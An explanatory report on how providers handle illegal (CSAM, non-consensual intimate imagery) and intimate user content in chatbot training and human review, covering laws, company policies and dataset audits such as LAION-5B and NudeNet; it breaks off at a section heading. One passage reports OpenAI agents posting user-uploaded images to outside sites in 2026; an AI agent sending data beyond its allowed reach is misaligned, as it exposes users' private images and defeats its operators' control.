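# Keeping illegal and intimate user content out of the data that trains chatbots

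## What kinds of material are at issue, and why can they not all be treated alike?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini replies to what people type and upload, and often makes or edits pictures. The company that runs it, the provider, receives everything they send, including sexual images, medical questions, confessions, photographs uploaded without the subject's knowledge, and sometimes material that is illegal to possess. Providers can store what they receive, have staff read it and train later models on it. The type of material determines which of these a provider may do and what it must do instead, but the boundaries between types are not always clear.

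### How a chatbot learns, and who sees the chats

A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of the next word. Training sets the weights, and training data are the text, images and ratings from which the model learns. The first and largest stage is pretraining. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model at first guesses the next word almost at random, but over millions of sentences, small adjustments to its weights make sensible endings ("right", "around", "back") more probable. OpenAI says its data come from the public internet, partner organisations, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide. It filters adult content out of the web portion.

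A pretrained model can continue a text but does not yet behave much like an assistant. To change that, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on more selective examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The model first learns from ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

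Some of those scores come from users. OpenAI added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies to the training for an April 2025 update, and the model became so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI believed that several changes together caused this, and that the ratings probably made the model more inclined to agree with users. In the same post, it acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. So a rating that helps shape the model can come from a conversation the user would share with almost nobody.

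Chats can also become training examples. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business customers' data by default.

Some chats also undergo human review, in which employees or contractors read, rate or label what users have sent. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers check a subset of chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and propose better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. The notice asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Gemini's default retention period, the time a provider keeps a chat or file before deleting it, is 18 months, but Google keeps chats that a reviewer has seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. These are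 the companies' own descriptions, and they contain no figures on how much of the chat content is sexual or illegal.

### Three classes of material

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is images, videos or other material showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. Many statutes and treaties still use the older term "child pornography". ECPAT, an international network of child-protection organisations, advises against that term in its *Terminology Guidelines* (2025) because it suggests that the child consented and that the material is a legitimate kind of pornography.

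Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. In *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of national laws by the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, only 10 countries had no legislation specific to CSAM. Another 48 had partial laws, and 28 of those did not punish simple possession.

AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with an AI system, whether or not it shows a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that offenders frequently create AI-generated CSAM from pictures of real victims. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic criminal images and videos of this kind in 2025. That count comes from reports of material online, so it doesn't show how much people upload to chatbots.

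An American chatbot provider that discovers a user has uploaded child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must report it to the CyberTipline, the reporting channel of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and preserve it securely. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) tabulate in *Position* who may access CSAM and who may train on it under American law. Reporting hotlines and the police may do both, while AI developers generally may do neither, apart from narrow exceptions. Developers have no general right to collect CSAM even if they only want to build a better filter.

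Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is real or synthetic intimate imagery of an identifiable adult, made or shared without that person's consent. The law mostly targets conduct such as creating or sharing these images. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compared England and Wales with the United States and found that merely possessing NCII is not a crime in England and Wales or under US federal law. England and Wales punish both creating it and sharing it. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 punishes only sharing, and requires platforms to act on a valid removal request within 48 hours.

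Suppose a man uploads a nude photograph of his former partner and asks the chatbot to write a caption. The picture does not show whether she agreed to this use, or to being photographed at all. The provider may learn the truth only if she complains, and it must then find the image and take it down. Such a removal duty suits public posts better than private chats, since she may never discover that the chat exists. Recognising her is also hard. Mai and colleagues point out that official guidance does not specify how closely an image must resemble a person before that person counts as identifiable. The targets are also increasingly people unknown to the public. In one study they cite, of requests on the forum 4chan for AI-made nudes, 55.8% concerned people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work.

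Intimate content is sexual, medical, emotional or similarly private material that is lawful to hold but that its owner would not expect strangers to see. A woman who describes her miscarriage to a chatbot, names her clinic and attaches a photograph of her discharge letter has done nothing that anyone should report. The provider should leave the exchange out of training or de-identify it, which means removing the names and other details that tie a chat to a person. OpenAI states that it separates chats from user accounts and filters out identifying information before using them to improve its models. Google likewise disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. Separating a chat from an account is easier than removing the identifying details inside it, such as the woman's name on her discharge letter.

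No single rule for "anything sexual" would work for all three uploads. Deleting everything immediately would suit the woman but destroy evidence in the abuse case. Keeping everything in case the police want it would preserve that evidence, but it would also create the store of private material that everyone else feared. Reporting every nude picture would send the police many lawful photographs of adults.

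Material has to be sorted before it can be handled, and the right class can depend on facts that a picture does not show, such as the subject's age. Mai and colleagues' definitions treat CSAM as never consensual, so an explicit picture that a seventeen-year-old takes of herself belongs in a different class from one that a nineteen-year-old takes, though the two may look much alike. Purpose can matter too. ECPAT gives the example of photographs of a child's genitals in a scientific textbook, which are not pornographic there but may become so if someone reproduces them on a pornographic website. A picture of a toddler's rash that a parent sends to a chatbot is roughly like the textbook photographs, but an automatic filter works only from the picture.

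### Why text is harder to place than images

A photograph of child abuse records a crime against a particular child, but a written account may not describe a real crime. Nearly the same paragraph about an adult abusing a child could come from a novelist, someone who writes sexual stories for arousal, a forty-year-old woman who has never told anyone what her uncle did, or a therapist who wants advice on responding to a patient's disclosure.

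The provider ought to respond very differently to each of these. The survivor's paragraph is intimate content of the most sensitive kind, and a provider that reported it as CSAM would be reporting a victim for describing her own abuse. The therapist's question contains the history of a patient who may never have used a chatbot or accepted its terms. The sexual story is illegal in some countries and legal in others.

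Canadian law treats some text as CSAM. Under Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), in its current form, a text counts if its "dominant characteristic" is that it describes, for a sexual purpose, unlawful sexual acts with a minor. A text also counts if it advocates or counsels such acts. A person charged over such material has a defence if what they did had a legitimate purpose in justice, science, medicine, education or art and posed no undue risk of harm to minors.

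Under those tests the survivor and the therapist should be safe, since neither writes for a sexual purpose, and the novelist can argue that the work is art. But every step requires a judgment about why somebody wrote something, and a provider's filter has only the text. Chats are harder to judge than books because a conversation can start as a story, turn into role-play and end as a confession. It is not obvious what the dominant characteristic of two hundred such messages is, or whether to judge each message or the whole exchange.

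### The definitions change at the border

American federal law takes the opposite course on text. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of Title 18, requires a "visual depiction", so it does not cover stories, however explicit, though obscenity law may still reach some of them. The definition does cover computer-generated pictures that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor. This "indistinguishable" test excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. The definition also covers pictures altered to show an identifiable minor in a sexual act.

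International treaties differ in much the same way. ECPAT's comparison shows that the United Nations protocol of 2000 on the sale of children covers "any representation, by whatever means", which includes writing and sound, whereas the Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention of 2007 covers only what "visually depicts" a child. The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 lets states add written and audio material.

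Countries differ on which sexual images of children are illegal. Of the 61 countries covered by *Global CSAM Legislative Overview 2024*, from the hotline association INHOPE, digitally generated CSAM is illegal in 40 and drawings in 44, with six deciding by context. British law treats an AI image indistinguishable from a photograph as a photograph, and deals with cartoons and drawings separately, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. In Germany, only some acts involving artistic or cartoon-like depictions are crimes, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026). ECPAT finds that pictures of children in erotic poses without any sexual act fall outside the main treaty definitions and are legal in many states, though Norway and Australia have laws that cover them.

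When legal definitions differ between countries, a social network can sometimes hide a post in one country and show it in another. A provider that trains one model for all its markets has to decide once whether an item goes into the training data. The cautious choice is to apply the strictest definition found anywhere, but that excludes a good deal of lawful fiction and probably some survivors' testimony.

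### Who is harmed, and the tools that do the sorting

The person depicted is usually not part of the conversation. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who fine-tune image models on existing abuse material to produce new images of the same victims, and they cite a survey in which 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported having been a victim of deepfake nudes. A less likely danger is that a model trained on such material will reproduce it. OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of what they learn from, which is a fair description of the ordinary case. But image generators do occasionally reproduce a training picture. Mai and colleagues cite a test that found 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most-duplicated training examples. The rate is tiny and the test did not use chat logs, but even one copy would harm a person whose abuse it shows.

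Users lose privacy when a stranger reads their confession or a model learns from it, and the checks that protect children can cause that loss. The checks can also harm the people who do them. Kale and colleagues note that exposure to CSAM carries a substantial risk of trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder, which is a strong reason to have software screen material first.

That software mainly uses hash matching or classifiers. Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, with the hashes of known illegal files. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes, compresses or slightly alters the image. A provider can obtain lists of hashes from NCMEC without holding the pictures. A classifier is a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as CSAM, so it can flag material that nobody has catalogued.

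Precision and recall measure how well such tools work. Precision is the share of flagged items that are illegal, and recall is the share of illegal items that the tool flags. If a collection holds 120 illegal files and a classifier flags 100 files, 90 of them illegal, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. The ten false alarms might include the photograph of the toddler's rash or an adult's private photograph, which a reviewer would then see. The thirty missed files stay in the collection, where a later training run could pick them up.

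## How do chats and uploaded images reach training data and human reviewers?

Most public information about how chats and uploaded images reach training data and human reviewers comes from the providers' own policies and help pages, and a leak at OpenAI in September 2026 adds a little more. None of it covers pictures scraped from the web. The policies describe what a company may do with a chat, which could be far more than it does with most chats. They don't show how many photographs are used for training or seen by reviewers.

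### One photograph, from upload to model

Suppose a woman finds a lump in her breast, photographs it and asks a chatbot whether she needs a doctor. The photo also shows her face and a prescription bottle with her name on it. It is lawful, intimate and easy to trace to her. No single company describes every stage of what happens to such a photo next, but together the companies' descriptions cover most of the process.

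First, the provider receives the file. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) uses "Content" to cover prompts, uploaded files, images, audio, video and data from connected services, and OpenAI may train on Content unless the user opts out. A newer version took effect on 10 September 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, summarises it in much the same terms. Google runs images sent to Gemini through Lens, its image-recognition technology, to identify what they show and read any text, which here could include the name on the bottle. At this point only the woman can remove anything, by cropping the picture or not sending it.

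Automatic safety checks come next. OpenAI monitors what users submit for illegal activity and misuse. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists NCMEC as a partner and links to the Internet Watch Foundation and to Safer, a commercial tool for detecting CSAM. An upload that matches a known abuse image should leave the ordinary route at this point, because the provider has to report it. Her photograph should match nothing, but a classifier may still flag it as nudity, and flagging can send a chat to places it wouldn't otherwise go.

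The chat then stays in her history, where she can delete it. OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons. Deletion does not remove copies that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from her account for training, so deleting the chat the same evening protects her more than deleting it a year later. She could instead have used a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not train on, although the ordinary rules apply again if she saves it.

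Her settings matter most when the provider selects chats for training or human review. If she has turned training off, the photograph should normally not be selected for either. Otherwise it becomes eligible, but may not be chosen. Google gives no figure for the share of chats that its reviewers see.

Next, the provider tries to remove details that identify the user. OpenAI uses Privacy Filter, a model it trained to detect and mask personal details such as names and phone numbers. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, the company says it works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, adds that the process strips out metadata, the hidden record that can include when and where someone took a picture. Three people familiar with OpenAI's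 practices told Reuters that identifying details might survive the process.

Names and phone numbers are easiest to find in text, but this woman's name is on a label inside a picture. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford comparison of privacy policies by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), reports that Microsoft told users of its chatbot Copilot that it tries to blur faces in images and remove their metadata. Blurring would hide her face but leave her name readable on the bottle. A provider could also drop the photograph at this stage because it shows nudity. OpenAI filters adult content out of its web data, but its help pages on training with chats mention only the removal of personal information.

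If the chat goes to human review, Google's rules allow the photograph to go with it. A reviewer might notice the face or the bottle and set the item aside, but Google's notice, which explains how reviewers handle poor answers, doesn't explain how they handle a photo of a recognisable stranger.

Finally, the provider trains on the chat or on the reviewer's improved answer, and after that there is no practical way to remove it from the model. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tells users in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that turning training off does not affect training runs already under way or models already trained.

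A leak from OpenAI gives some outside evidence that uploaded images reach training and testing systems. In September 2026 the company disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported 53 instances in which images uploaded to ChatGPT were posted to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. The images came from users who had not opted out of training. By then OpenAI had got most, but not all, of them taken down. It declined to tell Reuters whether they showed real people or when the agents posted them.

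Fifty-three is the number of known leaks, so it doesn't indicate how many images those systems hold. The leaks do show that uploaded pictures can be stored in viewable form in training and testing systems, even after filtering. The woman's photograph could therefore reach strangers even if no model ever learned to reproduce it.

### What each company allows itself to do

OpenAI trains on content from personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings and still keep their chat history. Archiving a chat doesn't affect whether OpenAI may train on it. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, their choice is saved only in that browser.

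Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users choose at sign-up whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window and had to answer by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. The new terms cover only new or resumed chats. Users who agree also let Anthropic keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

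It is debatable whether that counts as asking permission. In its help pages, Anthropic refers to users who "choose to allow" training. But the policy clause that ConductAtlas quotes lets Anthropic train on chats "unless you opt out", and King and colleagues classify the new rule as use by default. The two descriptions differ mainly in how they apply to users who click through a pop-up without reading it.

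When a Gemini setting called Keep Activity is on, Google saves chats, files and photos, trains on them and has human reviewers look at some. When it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Docs and the rest of Google Workspace. A separate setting, off by default, covers audio recordings and video from live conversations, but Keep Activity covers the transcripts.

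There is less public information about Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French guide, lists Copilot and xAI's chatbot Grok with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services that use chats by default and offer privacy settings. King and colleagues found that, as of May 2025, Microsoft offered an opt-out and said it did not train on the contents of uploaded files or on data from signed-in users under 18. Meta reserved the right to train on conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, and offered no clear way to refuse. According to Begeek, Meta's rules varied by country by September 2026, and users in the European Union had a right to object. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) covers both Grok and Meta AI.

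Business customers' data is not used for training by default. At OpenAI, this also applies to education and healthcare workspaces and to data sent through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI trains on an organisation's data only if the organisation opts in, and it invites API customers to do so by sharing feedback, test data or their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's consumer rule likewise excludes its commercial services, including its API. Google (2026) publishes separate privacy terms for business, education and public-sector customers.

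Because of this split, when someone uses a companion or therapy app built on one of these APIs, the model's developer will normally leave their conversations out of its training data. But the app's maker also holds those conversations and sets its own rules for them. The user may never learn which company's model is answering.

### What an opt-out does not stop

Feedback is the exception users are most likely to trigger by accident. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If the woman sent her photograph in the third message and pressed thumbs-up on the thirtieth, a reply about parking at the clinic, then on a plain reading the photograph becomes eligible for training.

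When a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, which can include more than one conversation, along with uploads and data from connected apps. Trained staff then review this material. Anthropic also treats material submitted through its feedback buttons as available for training. Developers have a sensible reason to collect it, since they can't learn much from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer that prompted it. But a user who is upset by a reply to something painful has good reason to press that button, and may well not expect to share the rest of the conversation.

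Safety review is the other large exception. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* states that the company may use chats flagged for safety review, including to train models for Safeguards, the team that enforces its usage rules. The policy clause that ConductAtlas quotes allows this even after an opt-out, and also allows use to "advance AI safety research". Google still uses temporary chats, and chats held while Keep Activity is off, to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers.

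There is a strong case for this exception, because a detector has to learn from examples of what it should catch, and people who misuse a chatbot could otherwise escape by changing a setting. But the exception also affects people whose chats the software flags by mistake. A survivor's account of childhood abuse or a photograph of a breast is much more likely to set off a filter than a question about tax, so the opt-out gives the least protection to some of the most private things people send. The exception changes little for CSAM itself, because the law bars training on it whatever a company's terms allow.

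Google's settings also do not control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data and uses that data to improve its services. How much this matters depends on how well the anonymising works. King and colleagues point out that details in a chat can identify someone even after their name is removed.

The training opt-out has several smaller exceptions. ChatGPT's voice mode and the full working environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each have their own training control. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access programmes for sensitive work such as cybersecurity, and it may train on content from these sessions on a personal account even if the user has opted out. The Trusted Access exception will rarely involve intimate content, but the voice exception could, since people may tell a chatbot things aloud that they would not type.

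### Connected products and shared chats

Chatbots increasingly draw on other services, which brings in material that users did not upload directly. If someone shares a picture from Google Photos with Gemini, Gemini's rules apply to it, and if Keep Activity is on, Google may use the picture to improve its services, with help from reviewers. When Gemini operates an Android app for a user, it takes screenshots that can include anything visible in the app. Reviewers also look at these if Keep Activity is on. A screenshot of a messaging app could contain a friend's intimate picture, and the friend would have no setting to prevent this.

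Google also lets users import their chats from other companies' chatbots. It treats them like Gemini chats and may train on them. Someone who opted out of training at one company could therefore make years of conversations available to Google by importing them. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records a July 2026 revision that explains what Claude shares with a connected service and what it receives from it. Microsoft and Meta have reserved the right to train on data from products that are not chatbots. King and colleagues found that Microsoft's sources included its search engine Bing and its news site MSN, and that Meta's included posts, photos and captions, but not private messages.

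Shared chats can also reach training data through the open web. When ChatGPT users created a link to share a conversation, OpenAI made some of those conversations available to search engines, then withdrew the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared chats from its Nova chatbot for search engines to index, with the user's name removed.

The training setting in a user's account does not stop other companies from copying a conversation that is on a public page. Five of the six companies in the Stanford comparison acknowledged training on publicly available web data, and a crawler that copies the page cannot detect that setting. King and colleagues report that search engines could index the chats, but not that any developer collected them, so this route into training data is plausible but not documented.

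### How the policies compare

King and colleagues examined what an ordinary user could learn from the companies' documents. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and cited an estimate that these companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to see what else the chatbots showed users, which gave them 28 documents. They labelled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

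They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, once Anthropic's later change is included. For Amazon the evidence was a notice inside Nova, because its written policies did not mention AI training. The findings that bear most on an uploaded photograph look like this, where "unclear" means that the documents were silent or ambiguous:

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
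|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a clear opt-out | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Trains on uploaded documents | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Trains on uploaded images | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trains on chats labelled by people | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

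The row on images conflicts with the paper's text, where King and colleagues name OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as companies that may train on images users upload. The current policies resolve this for two of them, since Google uses photographs when Keep Activity is on and OpenAI counts images as Content. The leaked pictures also support the text's account of OpenAI. Trained researchers read 28 documents and still did not give one consistent answer, so a worried user has little chance of finding it.

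Four of the six companies also appeared to train on children's chats, though Google did so only if a teenager opted in. Sexual pictures that teenagers take of themselves are CSAM, so illegal images could enter the training data through ordinary use of these accounts. OpenAI now lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats before training, though the other companies may do this without having published it.

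King and colleagues want companies to train only on the chats of people who opt in, mainly because most people never change a default. They add that a label such as "Improve the model for everyone" makes refusing feel selfish. Anthropic argues for wider use on the grounds that real conversations make its detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. That would matter to the survivor and to the woman with the lump, because fewer false alarms mean fewer strangers reading what they wrote. But this argument supports letting some users contribute, and doesn't show that a provider needs the chats of everyone who never checked the setting.

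California's Training Data Transparency Act now calls for developers to publish summaries of what they train on. King and colleagues expected little from it, because it requires only "high level summaries" and is hard to enforce. OpenAI's general account of how it develops its models, for example, lists users as a source of data without breaking that source down. Such a summary can be accurate and still leave out how many chats contained photographs, how many the filters rejected, and how many a person looked at.

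## What illegal and intimate material has been found in training data and review work?

Outsiders have learned what training data and review work contain from researchers who searched publicly downloadable image collections and from people who label data for AI companies and told journalists what they saw. The searches give firmer numbers, but they cover pictures scraped from the web, while the workers mostly described material that users had sent or recorded. Only the companies hold the files that would confirm the workers' accounts.

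### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, released it in 2022 for research on large image models, and developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. The list doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download them.

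In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms, began checking whether any of the links led to CSAM. Someone outside the university had found suspicious entries and couldn't get anyone to deal with them. Thiel could not look at the pictures, because American law gives universities no right to search for abuse images, even to count them. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) asked him how he checked the links without viewing the images.

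LAION had already scored its entries for how likely each image was to be "not safe for work". Thiel sent the addresses of the highest-scoring entries to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and checks its perceptual hash against those of known abuse images. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully examine such material. They removed false matches and marked the pictures in which they couldn't tell the person's age.

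Thiel then used the confirmed images to find others. The dataset came with a numerical summary of every image, and pictures of similar things have similar numbers, so Thiel could look up the entries closest to a confirmed image and send those to PhotoDNA too. In one portion of the dataset, searches from 27 matches returned 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

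PhotoDNA recognises only catalogued images, so Thiel also ran unmatched pictures through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the most suspicious ones to the Canadian Centre. He then compared exact hashes stored in the dataset with a list from NCMEC. Any change to a file completely changes its exact hash, so this test catches only identical copies.

PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken some 37 years. He therefore searched only the parts most likely to contain abuse images.

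### What the search found, and why the totals differ

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known child sexual abuse images, along with new ones that outside bodies confirmed. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) gave the totals as 3,226 suspected items, 1,008 of them confirmed by outside checks. The images came from many sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

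The confirmed figure is about one link in 5.8 million, and it is well established because it doesn't rest on software alone. The evidence for the other 2,218 items is weaker, but being unconfirmed doesn't mean they were cleared.

Thiel called his result "inherently a significant undercount". The lists of known hashes are incomplete, the "not safe for work" scores were not very accurate, he had no copy of the images as LAION had first seen them, and about 30% of the links he checked were dead. He told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher. His gut feeling was that it was two to five times higher.

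LAION (2024) reached a different conclusion after comparing the dataset with about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre, and with further hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and called that number a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners. It argued that well over a thousand of the links were probably dead.

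The two estimates are compatible because they count different things. LAION counted pictures that somebody had already catalogued, and its method could not find new abuse images or altered copies of old ones. Thiel was guessing at the total. LAION's point about dead links matters less for models than for the dataset. A link that was dead in 2024 may have worked in 2022, when developers were downloading the images, so the number of live links is a poor guide to how many abuse images Stable Diffusion learned from.

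The choice of hash list also made a large difference. The Canadian Centre's 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, while the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million produced 18. A developer who used only the second list would have concluded that LAION-5B was almost clean.

Thiel also found a good deal of NCII, such as nude selfies that their subjects probably never meant to publish. Nobody has counted this material, and hash lists of child abuse images would not find it. Laws on NCII also vary more from place to place, as the Stanford report noted, so it is less clear who would be responsible for removing it.

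### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. In its statement, LAION (2023) defended the "rigorous filters" it had applied before release. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law requires the immediate deletion of CSAM.

LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist only one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is partly fair, because people who find a security flaw normally warn those responsible first. But LAION had had other warnings. 404 Media reported that LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to remove such images but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 somebody reported a caption that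 seemed to describe child abuse to Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the dataset. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have kept out every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while assembling the list. Instead, LAION relied on its own image-recognition software and a set of keywords, some of which made little sense for the purpose. LAION now advises anyone who builds a dataset from the web to get hash lists from expert organisations, because filters alone are not reliable enough.

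If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images from its published list, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions to find them. For this reason, Thiel had come to think that the dataset needed a much more drastic overhaul. LAION removed far more entries than it had to. One version of Re-LAION-5B, released on 30 August 2024, leaves out about 65 million entries that combined a very high "not safe for work" score with suspicious wording. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million, including most adult content. The 2,236 links to abuse images are hidden among the millions of other removed entries, and LAION's staff never had to open any of them.

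LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as showing private, non-sexual details of children. On inspection, only some of the links showed such details.

The cleaned list does not change models already trained on the old one. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel commended the clean-up but wanted distributors to withdraw the "tainted models" as well. A day before the re-release, the company Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, calling this a planned retirement of old research models. Stability AI, which funded the development of Stable Diffusion, had told 404 Media that Runway released that version and that Stability's own models were trained on a filtered part of LAION-5B. Google said that only an early research model, which it never released, had used any LAION data.

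### NudeNet, a dataset for detecting nudity

NudeNet, a popular dataset that researchers use to build software that recognises nudity, contained child abuse images. Its makers gathered more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a search of the collection by image matching and by eye. The search found nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the charity had identified or already knew.

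This is strong evidence because people with the training and the legal right to look at the pictures examined them. The images that the charity only suspected of being abuse material remain uncertain, and the total is again a minimum, since its staff did not search for abuse material they hadn't seen before. NudeNet's rate, roughly one picture in a thousand, is thousands of times that of LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, but a collection made up largely of nude pictures from sites that don't reliably check ages was always likely to have a higher rate than a cross-section of the web.

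Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensic researcher at Purdue University, told 404 Media that she would not scrape nude images from Reddit for her research because she could not verify anyone's age, even though the site required users of those forums to be adults.

The NudeNet dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. After the Canadian Centre sent a removal notice, the images it had identified were no longer available there. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 works, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used the classifier or model. A researcher who uses only the classifier holds no abuse images but still depends on software trained on them.

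### CommonPool and the private documents on the open web

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an audit of lawful intimate content. The researchers looked for personal information in CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion images and captions gathered from snapshots of the web taken between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1% of the list (12.8 million entries). They did not search for CSAM, and CommonPool's makers had already removed images that their software recognised as sexual.

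The team used software to read the text inside images and flag likely names, numbers and addresses. The software made many mistakes, so they checked the flagged items by hand before counting them. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

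Their most careful estimate concerns résumés. A keyword search of a thousandth of the dataset found 3,770 possible examples. After discarding dead links, templates and illegible pictures, the team had 805. They matched 168 of these to real people by finding at least three of the same details in an online profile or news story. That suggests about 168,000 in the whole dataset, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. They reported the low end, which still leaves out people whose profiles are private and résumés that didn't contain the keywords.

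Some résumés gave the writer's religion, disability or criminal record, and some named other people, such as referees and children. The writers presumably meant them for employers. People also paste their résumés into chatbots for help with the wording, so a provider can receive them even if they never appeared on a website.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the face-detection software missed at least 100 million real faces. In a small check of 139 pictures that showed a face and linked a full name to a person's religion, race or sexual orientation, they found 20 in which the software had marked no face to blur. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn the blurring off.

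CommonPool's makers had warned from the start that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, and intended it for academic research. But its licence allows commercial use, and people have downloaded it and its smaller subsets more than two million times. Hong and colleagues mention someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. One of LAION-5B's creators replied that the website hosting the records was responsible.

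Public datasets get this scrutiny because outsiders can examine them. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but their makers keep the data private. For closed datasets, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose, as when Amazon reported suspected CSAM among material it had gathered for AI training in 2025. Chats are also closed to outsiders, who learn about them mostly from the people companies pay to read them.

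### What contractors saw in Meta AI chats

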